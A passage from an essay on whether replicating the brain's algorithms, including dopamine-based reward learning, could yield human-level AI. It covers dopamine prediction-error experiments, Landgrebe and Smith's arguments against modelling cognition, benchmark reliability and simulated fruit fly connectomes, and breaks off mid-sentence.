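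Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice in eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest at the start, when the mice expect nothing, and then shrink slightly. But the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, even though the mice had licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop. In another test, mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone, and the experimenters then permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. Temporal-difference learning predicts a weaker response to the tone because the reward comes later, but the response did not change significantly. When the experimenters stopped giving sugar after the tone, the tone kept triggering dopamine release well after the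 mice had stopped licking in anticipation.

Joe Paton told The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests and could explain most of the data with prediction errors. He thinks the experiments refute one version of the theory but not the others. Vijay Namboodiri, who led the work on ANCCR, called this a fair point but objected that no single version explains all the results. If defenders of the theory can pick a different version for each experiment, it could fit any result. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* defends temporal-difference learning partly by pointing to AI, where variants of it have outperformed humans. Their success is good evidence that the algorithm is powerful but very little evidence that mice use it.

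More recent evidence again favoured prediction errors. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that a reward followed a cue, then added extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the original cue. When the extra rewards had their own cue, neither response changed. Under ANCCR, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the association, because neither follows the original cue. Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if the animal also learns a value for the wait between trials. Unannounced rewards raise that value, so the cue is a smaller improvement on the wait. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the results reaffirm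 the older theory "against recent challenges".

Namboodiri's group responded with two papers in early 2026. If animals learn backwards from rewards, they should forget a link between a cue and a reward only when rewards arrive without the cue. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) trained mice on two tones, each followed by sugar half the time. One group then heard the first tone without sugar until they stopped responding to it. When the sugar returned, they relearned the link within a few trials. A second group also heard the first tone without sugar, but between those trials they heard the second tone and still got sugar for it. These mice relearned as slowly as they had first learned, and 40% never relearned. When the researchers suppressed dopamine as the second tone's rewards arrived, the mice kept their memory of the link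 between the first tone and sugar.

In the other paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave some mice 60 seconds between trials and others 600. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn that the cue predicted a reward and the second only 8.8, so both took about the same total time. Temporal-difference learning can fit either group. With a learning rate of 0.01, the cue's value reaches 0.6 after 92 trials, and with a rate of 0.1 it does so after nine. But the learning rate is a free parameter, and the formula doesn't explain why it should be ten times as high when rewards are ten times as far apart.

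The brain's wiring also provides evidence for the older theory. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports on work by Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard, which also took part in the 2025 experiment with extra rewards. When the group stimulated neurons in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, the dopamine neurons fired in a burst and were inhibited slightly later. The delayed inhibition in effect subtracts the signal of a moment ago from the present one, which is roughly what the term $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$ requires. The circuit behaved this way even in untrained mice. Namboodiri replied that the finding does not rule out ANCCR, which also subtracts an earlier value from a later one.

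Both sides rely on licking to show what a mouse has learned. But according to *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026), bursts of dopamine also affect how strongly an animal responds at that moment, so a change in licking need not mean a change in learning.

The replication argument does not depend on which theory of dopamine is correct. Under either theory, the animal learns from reward because rewards change what it does later, and researchers have written both theories as algorithms and run them on computers. The bigger gap in the argument is between these tasks and human intelligence. People probably share much of this learning machinery with monkeys and mice, but experiments in which animals anticipate juice are weak evidence about how people learn algebra.

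### Working memory and habit

Researchers usually study reward learning by having people choose repeatedly among a few options, then looking for the algorithm that best predicts their choices. Reinforcement learning algorithms predict these choices well, but the psychologist Anne Collins (2025) argued in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* that this success is misleading. She analysed seven datasets with 594 participants in all, including children as young as eight and people with schizophrenia.

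In the main task, participants saw familiar pictures, such as a cat or a cow, one at a time and pressed one of three keys. Each picture had one correct key, and participants found out after each press whether they had chosen it. They saw each picture 10 to 15 times, in blocks of two to six different pictures. With two pictures, people can rely on working memory, the small amount of information they can actively hold in mind. Six pictures are too many to hold in mind this way, so any slower learning process should become visible.

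Each picture had two wrong keys, and Collins looked at which one people pressed when they made a mistake. Someone who learns from mistakes should avoid the wrong key they have already tried more often. People did this in small blocks, but in blocks of six pictures they appeared not to do it at all in four of the five datasets that included such blocks. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in large blocks tended to be ones they had already made more often. They were learning the right keys too well to be just guessing.

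The standard model of this task combines working memory with a reinforcement learner that updates the value of each key in proportion to the prediction error. Collins tried many variants, including one in which the reinforcement learner ignored wrong answers completely. All of them predicted that people would avoid old mistakes more than they actually did, because working memory still had some influence in large blocks. The best-fitting model replaced the reinforcement learner with a habit process, which strengthens the link between a picture and a key each time the person presses it, whether the answer is right or wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, either kind of answer would raise a new link from 0 to 0.1.

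When Collins simulated a choice between two options, an agent that relied on habit alone performed at chance. But working memory makes people press the right key more often than the wrong ones, and habit then strengthens what they do most. With only two options, the outcome is easy to mistake for reinforcement learning. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Collins, describes it as "mimicking RL without computing values". A model combining memory and habit also fitted the data best in an experiment with 34 people in which the feedback was accurate only 92% or 77% of the time.

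In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026), an AI system searched for programs that predict people's choices among four options paying 1 to 100 points. In a simplified version of the program it found for this task, each new reward replaces the old value of the chosen option, as if the learning rate were 1. The values of the other three options drift towards the average of recent rewards.

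Collins leaves open the possibility that the brain learns values. A model combining working memory, habit and reinforcement learning also reproduced the pattern of mistakes, although it fitted worse overall. In earlier experiments, when people were tested later and working memory could no longer help, their choices were consistent with standard reinforcement learning.

The participants learned from reward, whatever the mechanism. Working memory and habit together use the rewards from a policy to improve it, so together they are a reinforcement learning algorithm in the broad sense. Habit alone is not, and working memory alone works only for very small blocks. Collins's results cast doubt on the narrower claim that people learn these tasks by slowly updating values.

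The participants also had a great advantage over the monkeys, because their instructions explained that the feedback was truthful and that the right keys would not change within a block. They learned how the task worked from language and used reward to learn which key went with the cow.

### How much the term covers

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has no doubt that the brain does reinforcement learning. He argues that if brain-like algorithms appeared on GitHub, everyone in AI would call them reinforcement learning algorithms and put them in the textbooks. He adds that psychologists used the term before computer scientists did, to describe learning in which actions with good results become more likely. But he concedes that the brain does not do reinforcement learning if the term covers only the algorithms AI researchers currently publish under that name.

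Byrnes says the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh dislikes the term for two reasons. It suggests that reward comes from the environment, when the brain constructs it from internal signals, and it suggests that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum. Byrnes thinks the two of them would more or less agree if he spoke of the brain's "Bellman-solving system" instead, after the equation that relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow.

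The broad sense of reinforcement learning makes the first premise easy to defend, but it includes some very simple learners. The biologist Horridge showed that headless cockroaches and locusts can learn from the results of their movements. In one experiment of this kind, a leg received an electric shock whenever it extended far enough to touch salt water. A leg from another insect received shocks at the same moments, whatever its position. When the experimenters then tested the legs separately, the first leg bent far enough to avoid the shock significantly more often than the second. If this is reinforcement learning, then people are reinforcement learning agents, but that cannot explain why they are more intelligent than a headless cockroach.

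Critics would look for the difference in innate structure and in learning by prediction, imitation and instruction. Schultz and colleagues themselves warned that animals can learn associations between events without reward. Sandeep Robert Datta, one of the scientists in The Transmitter's feature, suspects that dopamine signals "errors in general", in which case it could also serve learning by prediction. In *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, Rajagopal (2023) looks to animals for guidance on building AGI with reinforcement learning, and considers social learning, intrinsic motivation and meta-learning (learning how to learn) alongside choices based on simple reward.

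A defender can describe many of these as learning from reward, but needs independent evidence that the reward exists. Recordings from songbirds are one example of such evidence. When a songbird learns a new song, its dopamine neurons signal errors in its singing, which one could call prediction errors about an internal reward for singing well. One could also propose an internal reward for a child who copies a parent. But if one may invent an internal reward for every kind of learning without such evidence, the claim that people learn from reward becomes as empty as a reward written to match a replica's behaviour.

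The replication argument needs only the broad meaning. The stronger conclusion that training by reward would be enough to produce human-level intelligence also depends on how much people learn from reward, which none of these experiments measured.

### Where human rewards come from

Engineers write an artificial agent's reward function, but a brain has to work out for itself how rewarding something is. Daw told Mesa that scientists still do not know how it does this.

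Some of what animals find rewarding must be innate. The mice that Jeong and colleagues tested in 2022, for example, did not have to learn to like sugar. Evolution also equipped animals to learn what is good for them. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes a newly discovered pathway in which specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, linking a food's flavour to its nutrients.

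Even an innate reward varies in value. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, and dopamine neurons can stop responding to a reward when a better one is available. According to The Transmitter, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues offered male songbirds water while a potential mate was responding to their song. The males' dopamine neurons responded to the female's call but not to the water.

Human goals can be much further removed from biology. People have no innate desire to press the right key for a picture of a cow, yet doing so was rewarding enough for them to learn from it. Collins suggests in the abstract of a talk that working memory makes this possible. Someone trying to use Zoom for the first time has never found it rewarding before, but holding the goal in mind makes success rewarding, and the person can then learn from it in the usual way. Collins describes the evidence for this as preliminary.

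If Collins is right, many of people's rewards require some intelligence, because people have to understand a goal before achieving it can reward them. A program that copied only the brain's rule for learning from errors would have no innate rewards and no way to make new ones. A replica of a newborn would need both, and neuroscientists cannot yet specify either.

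## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that human cognition cannot be modelled

The replication argument's second premise is that an algorithm can replicate human cognition. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever write such an algorithm. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that mathematics rules out a machine that masters human dialogue in its full generality, and concludes that no computer can have general intelligence. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the human brain is too complex a system to model. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends it against their critics and is the most recent full attack on the premise.

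### The principle they oppose

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing were trying to define what a human clerk could calculate with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, can calculate anything that such a clerk can. The thesis is a claim about procedures, though people often attribute to it the idea that a computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain.

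The Church-Turing thesis would still be true even if a brain could do things that no clerk could do by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out that Church's and Turing's arguments do not support claims about simulating physical systems. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, likewise concludes that the thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain people's mental abilities.

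The premise needs a claim about physics, which Deutsch (1985) supplied in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. The claim, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". A simulation is perfect if its outputs have the same probabilities as the real system's in every possible experiment. Turing's example of the differential analyser suggested the same standard. Deutsch considered the principle empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, but physicists would have to give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

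Ordinary computers do not satisfy the strict version, because quantities in classical physics vary continuously and a digital machine cannot represent every possible value. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, which performs some tasks faster than a Turing machine but computes no additional functions of whole numbers. A weaker principle is enough for the replication argument. Copeland and Shagrir formulate it in *Physical Computability Theses* as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy.

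Copeland and Shagrir regard even this as an open empirical hypothesis. A truly random process, for example, might produce an endless string of digits that no Turing machine could generate. A replica could still be built, because it would need only the right probabilities and could get its random digits from a physical device. Another possible exception is a wave that obeys a standard equation. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that such a wave can start from computable conditions and develop in an uncomputable way, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible.

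### Non-ergodicity and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they do not object that the mind is something non-physical. Their objection is about mathematical models:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of the system.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
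3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. A complex system never settles into equilibrium, its parts affect one another in ways that depend on context, and the set of states it can be in changes over time. An airliner is complicated but not complex in this sense, because explicit equations capture how it behaves. Conversation is one of their examples of a complex system, because each remark changes the context and the speakers' intentions.

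The formal core of their case is that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over time along a single run equals the average over all possible runs. If $X_k$ is the value at step $k$ of one run and $E[X]$ is the average over all runs, then

$$\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_n}{n} \to E[X] \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times gets about the same average as a million people who roll it once each.

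Their example of a non-ergodic process, taken from Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, a gain of 5% per round. But a player who wins half the time multiplies their wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ every two rounds, or $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5%. If many players start with \$100 and play 100 rounds, their expected average is about \$13,150, but the median player has about 52 cents. Each player has only about a 14% chance of finishing ahead, and the average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

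Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Supervised learning chooses the model $f$ with the lowest average error on $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for $x_i$ is from the correct answer $y_i$. Developers use this average to estimate the model's error on future cases, which is justified only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future never comes from the same distribution as the past. Excellent results in training would then guarantee nothing about later performance.

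The gamble's rules are a complete model of it, and a short program can compute all the figures above, so the gamble does not show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. A program can also play it well. If a player stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round, a win increases the player's wealth by 12.5% and a loss reduces it by 10%, so typical wealth grows by about 0.6% per round.

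| Share of wealth staked each round | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | \$13,150 | \$0.52 |
| A quarter | \$346 | \$186 |

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is simple and does not generalise to real complex systems. But if a non-ergodic process can be this easy to model, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

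The step about learning has a similar gap, because the lack of a guarantee does not imply failure. People also learn from a past that differs from their future, and no theorem guarantees that what they learned at school will help them in a new job. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. They still have to show that no algorithm can have this ability.

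Their formula also describes learning from a fixed set of examples. A reinforcement learning agent that keeps learning gets new data from every action it takes, so it can adapt when its environment changes, though it may not do so in time.

### Obtaining a model of the brain

Defenders of AI sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network. They also object that it covers only fixed functions, whereas complex systems keep changing. But a person's policy takes their whole history as input. If someone laughs at a joke the first time and groans the second, their history has changed in between, so one fixed function can describe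 both reactions.

Landgrebe and Smith respond to the argument from physics by pointing out that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is a conjecture and that modern physics has very incomplete models of nature. Both points are fair, but Landgrebe and Smith do not identify any process in the brain that a computer could not simulate.

Their more substantial reply is about the data needed to simulate a brain from the laws of quantum mechanics. One would need the brain's Hamiltonian (the mathematical object that determines how its state changes), the initial state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this. Storing a single bit for each particle would take $10^{17}$ times as much memory as Turing thought a machine would need to play the imitation game well. A replica might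 need far less detail, though nobody knows how much human cognition requires. Existing simulations of a fruit fly's brain represent neurons and their connections instead of particles.

In this reply, Landgrebe and Smith write, "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". They claim only that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and initial conditions. They thereby concede that a suitable program exists, which is all the replication argument needs. Later, however, they call processes that nobody can model "not computable". The two statements are consistent only if "not computable" means that nobody can write the program.

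Landgrebe and Smith would probably answer that a program is of no use if nobody can ever find it. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build the replica. If they are right that nobody can find such a program, training by reward will never produce human-level intelligence, even though the replication argument is sound. But they would have to rule out every way of finding one, including those that do not start from a description of the brain.

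### A replica need not predict anyone

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system. This is true, but people cannot predict an open environment either. A simulated brain connected to a camera and a robot body would receive observations of its surroundings, as the original brain did, and would not need a model of them in advance.

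Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the actual weather only in part. But a forecast has to predict the weather at a particular place and time, whereas a replica of human cognition only has to be as capable as a person. Such a replica is more like a simulated atmosphere that produces realistic storms without matching any real ones.

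In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) grants for the sake of argument that no model can predict exactly what a given brain will do, just as none can predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit. But a model can still simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, a program could have human-level intelligence without making the same choices as any actual person. Simon adds that artificial neural networks are just as hard to duplicate for anyone who does not know their exact parameters, because one slightly stronger connection can change a decision and everything that follows. So the difficulty of copying an individual does not rule out that the individual is a computer.

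Simon also allows that artificial intelligence might always differ noticeably from human intelligence. The SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler, could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but people still made music with it. Similarly, a program that failed to pass for human could still have human-level intelligence. But a strict replica has to behave like a person, so this point supports the possibility of machine intelligence in general more than the replication argument.

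Landgrebe and Smith could answer that meteorologists can simulate a typical hurricane because physics describes its regularities, while intelligence consists in dealing with what is irregular. Simon's discussion of how people cope suggests a response. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People do not cope with complex systems if coping means controlling them as well as a perfect model would allow. They do cope in the sense of getting by with rules of thumb, but Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that a computer needs an adequate model of those systems to do the same.

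### Rapaport's criticism and learning without a model

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, criticised the book on two main grounds. The first is that Landgrebe and Smith claim more than they prove. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) points out that they claim no possible mathematics can model complex systems, not just that no known mathematics can. They compare this to the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program and input whether the program will ever stop. Turing's work led to a proof that no algorithm can do this, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, only evidence that current methods fail. Landgrebe and Smith cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future breakthrough, and Rapaport replies that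 people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus.

Rapaport sets a high standard by asking for a proof of logical impossibility. Nobody has proved from logic alone that a perpetual motion machine is impossible, yet engineers are right not to try to build one. Landgrebe and Smith themselves compare modelling a mind to building such a machine. But well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and no comparable law rules out an adequate model of a mind.

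Rapaport's second criticism is that a machine does not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith hold that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport responds that human drivers lack it too, and that we should judge the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents. Engineers built steam engines without being able to model them completely. Every model also leaves things out, and Rapaport argues that it must, because an agent that considered everything could never act.

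Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require a model to be perfect. They argue that nobody can model a complex system accurately enough to be useful, and they count a parrot as such a system because it can master a new situation without trial and error. Yet they accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and in the 2026 essay they give the example of language models, which get syntax mostly right. The disagreement is about whether partial models can become good enough, and the mathematics of non-ergodic processes does not settle that.

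Rapaport also rejects the book's assumption that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its cognition in software. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still do not understand feathers. Another route is Turing's child machine, which would acquire its abilities by growing up among people. Rapaport thinks this would need a new theory of learning, but sees no reason why the theory could not be computable.

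Neither learning nor evolution requires engineers to write equations for an adult mind. With a learning algorithm, engineers specify how the program changes, and its experience determines what it becomes. Evolution produced human intelligence without a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that engineers cannot reproduce evolution either, because it is a complex system like the brain. They also argue that much of human intelligence consists of practical skills that people use unconsciously, and that no relevant training data could ever exist.

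The claim about practical skills is a serious objection to learning from recordings and text, but a less serious one to reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error makes its own data. A robot learning to ride a bicycle does not need a record of how a cyclist balances if it can tell when it has fallen over. It may need to fall many times, and some skills are too dangerous or too slow to learn this way, but these problems concern sample complexity and do not show that no algorithm could succeed.

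### Doubts about benchmarks

If AI systems already have some general abilities, a theory on which machines can never have general intelligence looks less plausible. Developers usually support claims about such abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions had been in their training data.

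SWE-bench Pro was designed to limit such leaks. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of this gap is due to the newer problems being longer and harder. They also criticise Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous answers from two models, because some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. They see these cases as examples of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

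Leaked answers inflate models' scores, but some of the flawed tests lower them by rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI's staff examined only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis, but they predict that tests with constantly renewed problems will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. Unsolved problems are a good test of this because their solutions cannot have leaked into that material. By December 2026, AI systems had solved many such problems in mathematics. This counts heavily against the prediction, though it does not show that AI systems can match people at everything.

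### Gödel's theorem

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) recounts an older argument that the mind does something no algorithm could do, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas based in 1961 on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem applies to any formal system (a set of axioms with fixed rules of proof) that is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in this system". If the system proved the sentence, it could also prove that a proof exists, and would contradict itself. So a consistent system cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true.

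Lucas reasoned that a machine producing mathematical truths is equivalent to some formal system. A person can see that the system's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so Lucas concluded that the person is not that machine. Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument and conjectured that some mathematical insights are beyond any algorithm. Copeland and Shagrir call this conjecture highly controversial and note that if physical processes in the brain produce such insights, a Turing machine cannot simulate every physical system.

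The standard reply is that the person has shown only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To show that the sentence is true, the person would have to know that the system is consistent, and that may be impossible to know for a program complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Simon likewise doubts that people can recognise the truth of every such system's Gödel sentence. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, so a faithful replica of a person's reasoning would probably be inconsistent, and the theorem would not apply to it.

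### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind is different from having one, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he accepts that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. He denies only that the simulation would understand anything, so his objection does not count against a replica's ability. A simulated calculator gives real answers, and a replica's answers to a patient's questions or an algebra problem would be equally usable. Rapaport makes the related point that an emulation of information processing can be the real thing. Searle's objection and Block's lookup table would matter if "human-level intelligence" required understanding as well as competence.

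## The simulated fruit fly brain

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could collect enough data to simulate a brain. Neuroscientists have collected much of that data for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and several groups have built working simulations. The field's long-term goal is whole-brain emulation, copying a brain into a computer closely enough that the program behaves like the original for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts emulation with simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. In one of the report's examples, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

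### The wiring map and the model

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., 2024) describes FlyWire, a connectome of the whole brain of one adult female fly. It contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another. Another group had already cut the brain into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Other software estimated from the images which chemical each neuron releases.

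The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how they behave. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) assumed that every neuron follows the same simple rule. They modelled 127,400 neurons, from an earlier version of the map, as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Such a neuron has a voltage $v$ that rests at −52 millivolts (mV). Input from other neurons pushes the voltage up or down, and it constantly leaks back towards its resting value. If it reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, sending a signal called a spike to every neuron it connects to. Its voltage then returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. With time in milliseconds and $g$ for the input,

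$$20\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v + 52), \qquad 5\,\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

A spike reaches the next neuron after 1.8 milliseconds. For every synapse between the two, it raises the receiving neuron's $g$ by 0.275 mV if the sending neuron is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. A spike through one synapse raises $v$ by at most about 0.043 mV. A resting neuron is 7 mV below its threshold, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make it fire. Most connections have far fewer, so several neurons usually have to fire at nearly the same time to trigger a spike in the next one.

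The map supplied the synapse counts, and estimates of which chemical each neuron releases determined which neurons were inhibitory. The voltages and time constants came from earlier research on flies. Shiu and colleagues fitted only the 0.275 mV, choosing it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, and neuropeptides, which are chemical signals that can act over long distances. It also treats every neuron as silent until stimulated.

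### How often experiments agreed

Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding and on grooming of the antennae. In the largest test, they stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model and in living flies that they had genetically altered so that light would activate the neurons. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting no extension would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. The 10 correct positive predictions out of 11 are more impressive, because only 14 of the 106 types caused extension.

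Experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that the group tested, or 84% without the test of 106 types. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. The results depended on the details of the map. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one run out of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled those strengths.

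The errors often had identifiable causes. One type of neuron triggers feeding in real flies, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron was already silent, so inhibiting it changed nothing. Another type of neuron seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model lacks.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, and could fairly reply that this is one of them. It predicts parts of two fairly automatic behaviours, but not how flies court, fight or learn.

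### Adding a body

A living animal's brain also receives feedback from its own actions. To simulate that, researchers needed maps that include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. They now have one from a female and one from a male. In September 2026, after the release of the male map, videos spread online that appeared to show a simulated fly brain playing video games. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber makes little use of visual input and works on only one track.

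In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) connected both maps to simulated bodies. The wiring alone made both flies extend the proboscis in response to sugar and resist when something pushed a leg. In the male version, an approaching object activated neurons that trigger take-off. But neither fly could hold itself up, coordinate six legs or stay upright in the air. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for walking and flight, which the simulated brain could direct with commands such as "turn left".

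In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) report a more complex behaviour. Their fly, based on the female map, walked around obstacles to 95% of 32 odour sources, while a version with randomly rewired connections reached only 18%. However, the researchers wrote by hand the rule that turns the fly according to the difference in odour between its left and right sides. The network supplied only one number for this rule, the valence, which sets how strongly the fly turns towards the odour, or away from it if the number is negative.

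When Muñoz Arias rebuilt this system, the fly reached fewer sources, 22.8 of the 32. With the turning rule switched off, it reached 1.9, no more than a random walk would. With the rule on and the valence fixed at 1, shuffling the network's connections made no significant difference. In this rebuilt version, the wiring affected whether the fly approached an odour, but the hand-written turning rule steered it. Minnick and colleagues say that their own experiments do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

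In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulation has copied the animal's brain.

A better test is to compare activity in the simulation with activity in a living fly. At the 2026 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a digital fly in which motor neurons control each of 96 leg muscles. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns similar to those in real flies, according to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026).

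### Copying the wiring without the learning

The connections in the model by Shiu and colleagues never change. Apart from chance variation in its input, the model would respond to sugar on the thousandth trial exactly as on the first, even if every earlier taste had led to a shock. A network with fixed connections can in principle learn by storing information in its ongoing activity, much as people do in working memory. But Shiu and colleagues ran theirs for one second at a time and gave it no reward. They also treated dopamine, which acts as a learning signal in animals, as an ordinary excitatory chemical. Their model therefore partially replicates an adult's internal process but does not learn from reward. A version scaled up to a human brain without changing this might be intelligent, but it would not be a reinforcement learning algorithm in the strong sense.

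Minnick and colleagues did add a learning rule. They applied it to the mushroom body, a part of the brain that flies need for learning about odours. Its Kenyon cells respond to odours and connect to output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. In real flies, dopamine released while an odour is present weakens some of these connections. The simulated rule works in steps of 50 milliseconds. While a punishment signal is on, the connection from Kenyon cell $i$ to output neuron $j$ accumulates a change of

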